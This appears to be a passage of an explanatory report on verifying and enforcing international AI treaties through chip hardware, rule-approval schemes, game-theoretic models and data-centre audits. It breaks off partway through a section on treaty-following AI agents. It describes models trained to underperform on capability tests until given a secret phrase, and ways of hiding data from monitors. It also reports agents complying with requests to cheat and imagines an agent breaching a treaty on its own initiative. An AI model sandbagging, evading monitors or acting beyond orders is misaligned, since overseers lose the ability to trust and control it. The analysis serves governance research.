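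David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the first report, originally proposed that FlexHEG chips would check all the rules themselves, without any authority needing to know where they were or what they were doing. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Some rules need human judgement, and no government should trust an untried enclosure without occasional inspections. Inspectors need a list of who has the chips and where they are, so states would lose some of the privacy that made the idea attractive.

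### Perplexity as a capability limit

A cap on calculations also becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, then over $N$ of them

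$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would forbid models from going below some number. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

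A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested using Pachocki's yardstick. Their proposal was for pledges between companies, but a treaty between states would need a yardstick too. This one would suit chips because a guarantee processor could check a perplexity score with simple arithmetic, without any judgment about what counts as dangerous.

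Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the effort to find shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as coding and solving science problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead.

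FlexHEG chips could help against the crudest cheating by confirming that a developer uses the same model it tests. They would not easily detect a model that its developer had trained to predict badly until it received a secret phrase. A similar problem affects any capability test that a developer wants its model to fail, and Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem.

Even a perplexity cap that is honestly kept might leave a lot of room for progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, at a given perplexity, open-weight models' scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doubts we can assume, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. The leader's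 AI could then keep improving without any breach of the agreement, even if a rival was relying on the cap.

Measuring perplexity might still be better than only counting calculations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, of the AI evaluator METR, who thinks perplexity is an improvement because much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. States could combine the two caps and also limit reinforcement learning, but each added limit would give the chips more to check and developers more to argue about.

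### How close the hardware is

Engineers have built parts of FlexHEG, but not the whole device. An early prototype takes detailed power measurements from outside a chip, which could help reveal what kind of work the chip is doing. IBM and Private Machines sell enclosures with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard, but these protect small cryptographic processors, which are much easier to cool than AI chips.

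Some AI hardware can already run a model in a protected area and provide evidence of what software is running there. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated how a company could use such hardware to lease out a valuable model without revealing its weights to the customer. Other researchers have used similar hardware to test a model while keeping the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that this approach is practical for smaller models now, but that the largest ones need better protection for the AI chips themselves.

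Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that those most useful for treaties were the least mature. Counting calculations on the chip, with protection against cheating, still needed research and had no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

They thought that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, a small fraction of the cost of a war or even a single large data centre. IFP, an American think tank, has called for a publicly funded programme to develop such hardware. The cost to chip users matters more. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate an increase of 1 or 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if political or corporate leaders strongly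 supported it.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment might take two to four years if engineers could easily add FlexHEG to existing chips. Building it into new chips would be more secure but slower. For this, Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough.

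If chipmakers had started on the built-in version in December 2026, it would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034. A rival that expects to lose its ability to resist within three years could not wait for it. The version added to existing chips might arrive in time, but it would be easier to remove.

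## Who may change the rules, and when the agreement holds

A ruleset that nobody could change would soon stop working. Developers would find gaps in it, engineers would find bugs, and a fixed cap on calculations would allow more capable models every year. FlexHEG chips would therefore accept new rulesets, and whoever approves them would have some control over every chip in the system.

Plans for an AI treaty can easily leave out how decisions will be made. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends that the United States and China agree to delay building AI that far exceeds human ability until 2040. A critique from the same year, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan details how governments would see all use of compute but contains no procedure for making decisions. Aarne and Petrie do sketch such a procedure.

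### Approvers or votes

In the basic design, a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign a new ruleset. Factories would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor, which could then reject any ruleset missing one of their signatures.

Every approver can veto rule changes, so no group of states can use the chips against another approver. But the approver least worried about a danger can also block rules against it. Each extra approver makes it more likely that one of them will hardly be worried at all, and slows agreement. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run by a few great powers, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that the smaller states could act together as one approver.

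The alternative is to let a ruleset take effect once it has k out of n votes. States could hold different numbers of votes, and a large company might bargain for one. Suppose a ruleset needs 7 votes out of 10. A state with 4 votes can block any change, because the others have only 6 between them, but a state with 3 cannot. In general, a veto takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie print n − k, which is one too few.)

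If a state has no veto, the others could vote to slow down a type of chip that it mainly uses, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can also change how chips accept later updates, so the same majority could take away the outvoted state's remaining votes. Major states would probably insist on a veto, which would bring the system back to relying on approvers. They might accept less if they feared that one state would dominate but didn't know which, though this is more plausible before any state has a clear lead.

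### Rules that expire

After a new ruleset is signed, a state could still leave its chips on an older, looser version. To prevent this, each ruleset would have an expiry date, enforced by a clock in the device, after which the chip would lock down until its owner installed a current ruleset. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, which may need urgent repairs, and longer periods, such as three months, once the software is stable.

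States could instead just attest to which ruleset they are running, but this is open to abuse. If chips can go back to an older ruleset, a state can install the new one, attest to it and then switch back. If they can't, a state can wait until its rivals have updated and be the only one still able to break the new rules.

Expiry makes a veto much more powerful. If an approver refuses to sign new rules, every chip stops when the current rules run out, whereas rules without an expiry date would stay in place. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the old ruleset.

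### Three blocs and a deadline

Suppose the approvers are the leader, its rival and a bloc of smaller states. The current ruleset caps training runs at $10^{26}$ calculations and expires on 31 March. The leader wants to raise the cap tenfold. The rival wants to lower it tenfold, because better algorithms have made models trained under the old cap unexpectedly powerful. The smaller states would accept either change in return for access to the leader's best models. On 30 March the three still have no ruleset they will all sign, so whether the cap continues after 31 March depends on how many of them must sign to extend the old ruleset.

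| Signatures needed to extend | Who can make the chips stop | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | The leader extends the old cap by itself |
| Two | Any two | The smaller states side with the higher bidder |
| Three | Any one | Each bloc can demand concessions |

If one state's signature is enough to renew the existing cap, no state can demand concessions by threatening to withhold its own. But the leading state can then keep renewing that cap while its algorithms improve, so it benefits when the states can't agree on a new one.

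If two approvals are required, the leader needs the smaller states, which can ask for its models in return for their approval. They could also join the rival in refusing, and the two could then make demands of the leader, although their own chips would stop too. If all three approvals are required, the rival can refuse alone and bet that the leader, whose economy depends most on AI, will give in first. An approver with a secret way around the locks could make this threat with little harm to itself. According to a comment on the critique of *AI 2040*, governments could also use the power to cripple each other's economies in disputes unrelated to AI.

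Extensions also allow a less visible kind of cheating. Suppose all three blocs sign the lower cap after all. If one signature can extend a ruleset, the leader could secretly extend the old one as well and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but gives more power to those who refuse. Chips could attest to their current ruleset, but a state might claim that some had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict. The details are still an open research question. As Petrie and Aarne point out, anyone can prove that a state signed something by showing the signature, but proving that it did not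 would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key. An undeclared copy of the key would therefore defeat the scheme.

### Limits on the approvers

When a ruleset expires, the chips could fall back on a baseline ruleset that always permits some computing, instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any computing on a cluster too small to be dangerous, as well as specific tasks that some authority has permanently approved, such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place.

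In the example, hospitals and banks could then keep using approved models on 1 April, but training of large new models would stop. The more the baseline permits, the less anyone gains by threatening to let the ruleset expire. Aarne and Petrie even consider accepting each approver's veto over AI research, on the grounds that research with such large consequences should have every major power's consent.

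The baseline has its own weaknesses. A state that could approve tasks by itself could exempt its own projects from the rules. A model that looked safe when it was approved might turn out to be dangerous. Because forcing users to update a baseline is hard, a loophole in it might stay open permanently.

Approvers could also restrict what later rulesets may contain, for example with a ratchet, which lets a rule move in only one direction. If rules could only loosen, no future group of approvers could tighten them to put pressure on a particular country. But a higher cap would need approval only once, and the approvers could not lower it again if the resulting models proved dangerous. A rival that relies on the cap would prefer a ratchet that only tightens, although a limit set too low by mistake could then never be raised.

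Petrie and colleagues doubt that early FlexHEG chips could enforce limits on future rules. The chips would need a precise definition of, say, a "backdoor", and a bottom layer of software that could never be changed and so had to be right the first time. A rule that a single number may only move in one direction would be easier to define, but would still need that permanent layer. The people who set the rules may also not want to limit their own future choices.

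To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off people's phones and personal computers, and write into national law that the system may address only real threats to international security. They would also let any one of several major states license a chip, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips could be switched off. This would protect a company or a small country from persecution, but would not restrain a leading state that was itself one of the licensers.

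### Verifying or enforcing

Much of this trouble disappears if the chips only report what they do. In a verification-based agreement, states use FlexHEG chips to prove that they are following agreed norms, but the chips block nothing. A government always knows what it is proving and can refuse. If it refuses or breaks the norms, the others retaliate, most likely by dropping the norms too.

Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone would probably be more stable than enforcement, even though a state could leave an enforced agreement only slowly, by replacing its chips. A state would be tempted to cheat by the head start it expects to gain. Under verification, the other side can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects the cheating. Under enforcement, a state that has secretly learned to bypass its chips can race ahead while its rivals' chips still restrict them, and can refuse to sign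 any update that would lift those restrictions.

Preventing cheating is worth more than responding quickly if a brief burst of it could do irreparable harm or win a decisive advantage. With almost real-time verification, a cheater might have only hours, and in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that this would be enough. They do worry about what happens after a verification-based agreement collapses, because each side would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for whatever the agreement had forbidden.

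A middle option is for a state to lock its own chips into a ruleset for a fixed period, in a way that others can verify and the state itself cannot undo. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing such commitments well before they lapse. If two states each committed for six months and renewed every three, a state that planned to leave would give at least three months' warning. They could also take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit everything first. No outsider would set the rules, but the leading state could still leave after giving notice.

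### The arithmetic of leaving

Aarne and Petrie support their view with a small model of two equal states that have an agreement and could break it to restart the race. Each state values the agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth $U(W)$, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth zero. $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. $P(W \mid D)$ is the chance that the state that defects first goes on to win. The agreement holds if defecting is worth less than staying:

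$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1$$

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Defecting is then worth 1.35 times the chance of winning, so the agreement holds if that chance is below 1/1.35, or 74 percent. Fast detection should keep the first defector's chance of winning closer to 50 percent.

The result depends heavily on $U(W)$, the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to a 56 percent chance of winning. Above about 2.2, a state with a 50 percent chance would defect. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between two kinds of states. The value would be near 1 for states that care mostly about keeping what they have, and could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for states that value each extra resource equally. Their 10 percent risk is loosely based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher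 gave at least a 5 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

If the risk is high enough, no state should defect even if it is certain to win. Setting $P(W \mid D)$ to 1 in the formula gives

$$P(\text{doom}) > 1 - \frac{1}{U(W)}$$

This threshold is one third when winning is worth 1.5. Aarne and Petrie print a different condition, $P(\text{doom}) > 1/U(W)$, which does not follow from their formula. The two agree only when winning is worth 2. If winning is worth 4, the printed condition implies that any risk above 25 percent is enough to deter defection, but the correct threshold is 75 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, a state that valued winning at 4 would still defect with only a 36 percent chance of success.

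When the formula holds, Aarne and Petrie call the game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for hares if either doubts the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust problem of this kind. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries tend to race when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, even if both would be better off holding back. The disagreement is largely about the size of those benefits and risks.

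### When one side is ahead

The model looks much less reassuring when one state is far ahead. With the same prize and risk, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215 from racing, which is more than 1, so it defects. On the numbers in Aarne and Petrie's own example, a state with an 80 percent chance would also defect, since racing would be worth 1.08, although they suggest that such a state might join an agreement. The risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 17 percent to deter that state, and 26 percent to deter the leader with a 90 percent chance.

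A large lead may also reduce the risk. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state sure of winning could give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully. At a risk of 30 percent, racing is worth 0.945 to the leader, so it stays in the agreement. If the leader can use its lead to cut the risk to 20 percent, racing is worth 1.08, so it leaves.

Verification alone therefore looks much weaker against a dominant leader than between equals. If the leader leaves the agreement, the rival can respond at once but probably still loses the race. Enforcement has an advantage here, because a leader that wants to leave cannot do so while the locks hold. But the leader has to join first, preferably while the race is close. At even odds, racing is worth only 0.675 to each side, and both gain by signing.

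A rival that has already fallen behind could offer the leader concessions, because racing is worth only 0.135 to the rival and it has a lot to gain from a deal. If the two states can divide the agreement's total value of 2 however they like, the leader would need more than 1.215, which leaves the rival up to 0.785. If the leader later became certain to win, it would want at least 1.35. If AI also doubled the value of winning to 3, the leader would expect 2.7 from racing, which is more than the two states have to share, so no concession could keep it in a verification-based agreement.

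The leader looks more cooperative in a different model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make AI safe. In the case where the frontrunner starts with a 90 percent chance of winning, the winner takes all, and uncertainty is at the lower of the paper's two levels, the formulas imply that the frontrunner pauses even against a racing rival if losing control of AI would be about as bad as winning would be good. The laggard pauses only if losing control would be about 3.7 times as bad as that, because racing against a paused frontrunner (an outcome labeled "Subversion") raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

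The two models differ in what happens to the frontrunner's lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner that pauses together with its rival still has a 90 percent chance of winning afterwards. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the frontrunner gives up the race in return for equal standing. A leader may well accept a pause that preserves its lead but refuse a settlement that ends it. Under such a pause, however, the rival would still probably lose, as it feared.

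### Time and will to respond

Retaliation also takes time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause in which the follower starts six months behind the leader and both countries keep adding chips. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it starts after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The visible gap between them stays the same, but the leader has less time to notice and respond.

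In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. As the window for catching cheating shrinks, keeping that chance constant takes more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

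Near-equality makes an agreement harder in Gan's model, whereas it helped in Aarne and Petrie's. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, which is too short for an agreement at Gan's original monitoring cost. However, Gan assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the main simulation, a leader that paused for all three years while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

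The injured side must also want to respond to a breach. If an open race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario from which Gan took several inputs, the leader would rather stay paused than race, so the follower can cheat without fear of retaliation. After about six months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the leader's threat to race believable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can hold from then until a little after month ten. A higher risk of catastrophe always makes an agreement more stable in Aarne and Petrie's model, but in Gan's it can also make the leader unwilling to punish a breach.

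## Checking a rival's data centre when neither side trusts the other's chips

Verification can sustain an agreement only if each state can find out what the other's data centres are doing. FlexHEG would check this with a processor that both states trust, but they may never agree on one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical impurities in its silicon, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Inspectors would struggle to detect this even with an electron microscope. Three decades of work on nuclear treaties produced no shared electronics beyond very simple chips.

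In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each state use its own computers and that the two compare results. Both states need to trust only simple parts, such as the optical splitters that copy a light signal from one glass fibre into two. The simplest splitters are just two strands of glass fused together, so an inspector with a microscope can look for anything that shouldn't be there.

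The design, sometimes called the Glass Perimeter, is still a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya's goal is for states to be able to add it to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet built the whole system.

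### Following one answer through the system

The operator is the state that runs the data centre, and the verifier is the state that checks it. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would operate its own data centres and verify the other's. Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in the data centre.

1. Splitters on the cables copy the question and the answer to a small device supplied by the verifier. The device cuts the traffic into slices and computes a hash of each, without working out what the slices contain.
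2. The device sends only the hashes out of the building. The operator receives a copy through another splitter and computes the same hashes, to confirm that the device is leaking nothing else. The operator's equipment then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in the timing or colour of the light, and the verifier's device checks that the hashes are unchanged.
3. The operator stores the original traffic and keeps a log of what each slice contained.
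4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them. The request travels along a link that carries light in only one direction.
5. The operator sends the matching traffic, the model's weights and some technical settings to a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The room holds three sets of computers, which the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply. They check the traffic against the hash, rerun the model on the question, compare the new answer with the recorded one, and check whether the agreement allows this use of this model.
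6. If the computers agree, they release a short signed verdict to both states.

The operator can't rewrite the record after the request arrives, because the verifier already has the hash. The verifier learns only whether the computation passed.

An operator that can't produce traffic matching the hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the computation or just recorded a setting wrongly. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the states have to investigate. The verifier's computers could also leak secrets one bit at a time by failing on purpose, so the states would agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

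### Other ways out of the building

All this is of little use if data can leave without passing a splitter. An operator could hide messages in the technical header that accompanies each packet of data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that overwrites the parts of the header that it can. Some of these parts must stay unpredictable to keep hackers out, so the gateway fills them with random numbers that the two states generate together. Each state commits to a number before either reveals its own, so neither can steer the result. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

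Servers could also send signals by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use filters, sensors and jamming to keep these leaks below about a kilobit per second, because stopping them completely is much harder. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than half a minute. The system is therefore much better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at stopping someone outside from getting short answers from it.

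Leaks from the audit room are more dangerous for the operator because the verifier's computers handle the operator's weights there. Cankaya wants much stricter shielding for this room, which is practical because the room may need only three racks of servers.

### How many checks are enough

Rerunning every computation would take roughly a second data centre, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share $p$ of the traffic breaks the rules, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is

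$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of the traffic broke the rules, the chance that 300 checks would all pass is about 5 percent. So if all 300 pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the traffic broke the rules. In general, $n$ checks without a failure put the limit at about $3/n$, because setting the chance that all of them pass, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$, where $p$ is the share of traffic that broke the rules.

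The number of checks is the same for a data centre of any size, but more cheating could go undetected in a larger one. The table uses Cankaya's example of a data centre with 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day, and assumes that forbidden requests need as much computing as permitted ones.

| Checks in a day, all passed | Largest share that could plausibly break the rules | Requests a day | Equivalent in chips |
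|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 500 million | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 170 million | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 million | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million | 60 |

How much 1 percent matters depends on the rule. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, 2,000 chips would need about four years to reach a cap of $10^{26}$ calculations. But 170 million forbidden requests a day could be enough to plan cyberattacks or help design weapons. A verifier worried about such uses would want at least 10,000 checks, which is still fewer than one request in a million.

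Steady cheating is easier to catch than a short burst. A state that broke the rules with 1 percent of its traffic would pass all 300 daily checks about one day in 20, but its chance of passing every day for a week would be less than one in a billion.

The states might eventually replace the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim about secret data without revealing the data. With an existing method, one chip takes about 13 minutes to prove one request to a fairly small model. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 percent of those in the example, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. Proofs for larger models would take more computation, and the proofs can't yet reproduce a chip's rounding errors exactly.

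### What the sampling assumes

The $3/n$ rule holds only if the operator can't predict which computations the verifier will pick, and if checking a computation that contains a violation always detects it. If checks detected only one violation in ten, 300 passes would put the limit near 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

Random checks also depend on how the log divides work into entries. If a short question and a month-long computation each count as one entry, a state could hide an enormous job in a single entry, and the checks would almost certainly miss it. The verifier would have to limit the computing behind each entry or check large jobs more often.

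Rerunning a computation can show which model produced an answer, and checking that model against an approved list is simple. But rerunning can't reveal a model's hidden aims, and deciding whether an answer helped someone plan an attack takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors to make such judgements. Commenters on Cankaya's draft object that these inspectors would raise false alarms, and that a cheating state could hide its violations among the false alarms.

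Suppose the inspectors wrongly flag one innocent computation in 1,000. With 10,000 checks a day, the verifier would get about 10 false alarms daily. A state that broke the rules with 0.1 percent of its traffic would add about 10 real ones. The verifier might notice that alarms had doubled but struggle to prove which were real. The $3/n$ rule would no longer apply, because it only covers cases with no failures. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm until they can attribute it to an error or to cheating, but leaves the procedure open.

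### Why training is harder to replay

A model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so an auditor can rerun one answer without rerunning the others. The main difficulty is that chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. If a chip keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the two 4s are added first. Cankaya proposes that the operator record whatever determines the order, such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. In a proof of concept, Cankaya used such records to reproduce the results of a small open model exactly.

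One commenter feared that exact replay would force operators to re-engineer their software and push them towards unmonitored chips. Someone pointed out in reply that popular programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted that this was true when models answer questions, but not when they are being trained.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an auditor needs the model's complete state at that point to rerun a step. For a model with a trillion weights, this is typically at least three trillion numbers, because common training methods also keep two running averages for each weight. The chips exchange most of their data inside the building, where splitters on the outside cables can't record it. Monitoring training would therefore require a perimeter around the entire group of chips, or splitters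 on the internal cables, which are much faster.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that the operator save the model at intervals and that the verifier rerun randomly chosen stretches of training between saves. If the operator saves the model 1,000 times, 300 checks repeat 30 percent of the training. With 100,000 saves, the same number of checks repeats only 0.3 percent, but storing the saves would take at least 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes), even at one byte for each number saved.

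A dishonest operator could also join records from two training runs. Almost every stretch would then pass, and random checks would probably miss the join. Researchers have proposed defences, such as shuffling the training data in an order the operator can't choose and testing whether each saved model remembers the data it was last trained on, but they have tested these only a little. A fixed random order also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. A reply to the commenters suggests first monitoring how states run models, and relying on audits of finished models until training can be verified.

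### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

Even perfect checks at every known data centre would not rule out hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to expose it. If verifiers would catch 99 percent of cheating at declared sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, a state that planned ahead would have about an 80 percent chance of getting away with cheating at a hidden site. Cankaya's design does not cover hidden sites.

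One answer is to track the chips. Baker and colleagues would have verifiers check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from the factory until their destruction, using inspections, cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. The $3/n$ rule applies here too. If a state registered 2 million chips and 300 checks found every sampled chip in its place, 1 percent of the total, or 20,000 chips, could still plausibly be missing. At the same speed as before, these would reach $10^{26}$ calculations in less than five months. Reducing that number to 2,000 would take 3,000 checks. The sample can't include unregistered chips, so those sold before tracking began are a particular problem.

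Inspectors could also visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But they can only visit sites they know about. Satellite photographs and intelligence can show roughly how much a country is investing in computing and power supply, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Baker and colleagues note, however, that electricity has many other uses, so accounting for all of it would be more intrusive than accounting for chips. A state could also hide chips underground or underwater, or spread them over many small sites.

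A state needs people to help hide a data centre, though, and some of them may reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, giving them regular private meetings with verifiers, and interviewing other staff. National intelligence agencies can look for leaks without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has often learned of violations from such agencies rather than from its own work.

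The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of 200 people independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 percent, compared with 18 percent for 20 people. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. They will also fall if AI takes over more of the work.

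### How soon states could do this

Parts of Cankaya's system use ordinary technology. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, already uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has shown that the complete system could withstand a determined government.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They concluded this even though they assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the computing needed. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after those five years, which would probably make promises to use AI only defensively hard to check.

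Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, could start much sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work. A rival that must decide within three years whether to trust the leader may have to rely mostly on these.

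### Who responds to a breach

Even if the system works and the audit room reveals a violation, someone still has to respond. Baker and colleagues treat enforcement as a separate step, with options that range from no longer following the rules that were broken to sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes. Nuclear inspections work similarly. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments decide how to respond.

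Cankaya's design assumes that a cheating state wants to keep its cheating secret. A state that no longer cares about secrecy could disconnect the verifier's equipment. The verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped, but could not shut down the chips. That warning, or the discovery of a violation in old records months later, helps a rival only if it can still catch up or retaliate.

States could make the response automatic with operating licences. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier renew these licences only while the chips' owner follows the rules, so a failed audit would limit the owner's computing without anyone having to decide to retaliate. But both states would again have to trust the same hardware.

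## AI agents trained to refuse treaty violations

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that would obey their state's instructions except where doing so would breach a named treaty. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. It needs some understanding of an order to carry it out, and the proposal would use that understanding to identify orders the agent should refuse. Guarantee processors and audit rooms can't easily tell whether an AI's answer helped someone plan an attack.

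Training AI agents to refuse treaty violations extends a proposal for domestic law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, such as government work, should be loyal to their employers only within the law. Current models can read a statute or treaty directly, so programmers do not have to translate each rule into code, as legal scholars used to assume they would. Developers could instead train an agent to respect the law in general and then give it the text that applies.

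### Loyal agents and deniable breaches

O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal but ignores the law an "AI henchman". Governments that want illegal work done have to find people willing to do it. Officials may refuse on moral grounds, tell a journalist, or worry about prosecution, foreign sanctions and their careers under the next government. These concerns would not restrain an AI henchman. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which AI agents went along with requests to cheat much more often than humans did. People often got an agent to cheat without telling it exactly what to do.

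A henchman might also breach a treaty without any order, because it calculates that its state would benefit. Suppose a cyberattack cuts power to the rival's capital, and investigators trace it to one of the leader's agents. The leader can say that nobody ordered the attack, and this may be true, but the rival has no way to tell and may well assume that the leader ordered it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that even a government that intends to keep a treaty will struggle to prove it if its agents might break the treaty on its behalf.

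### One order, step by step

Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch how an agent could check a goal, and each step towards it, for treaty violations before acting. The agent would do this in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

Suppose a treaty between the leader and its rival forbids "interference with critical infrastructure" and tells agents to refuse anything with more than a 5 percent chance of being a breach. An official orders one of the leader's agents to probe the control systems of the rival's power grid and list those that respond to outside commands. (The treaty and the percentages are invented.)

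1. The agent looks for treaty issues in the order and in its own plan. This order names a power grid, so the issue is obvious. A vaguer order, such as estimating how long the rival's factories could keep running in a war, might raise no issue until the agent considered probing the grid to find out.
2. It finds the provision that applies. An annex to the treaty lists power grids as critical infrastructure, so the open question is whether probing counts as interference.
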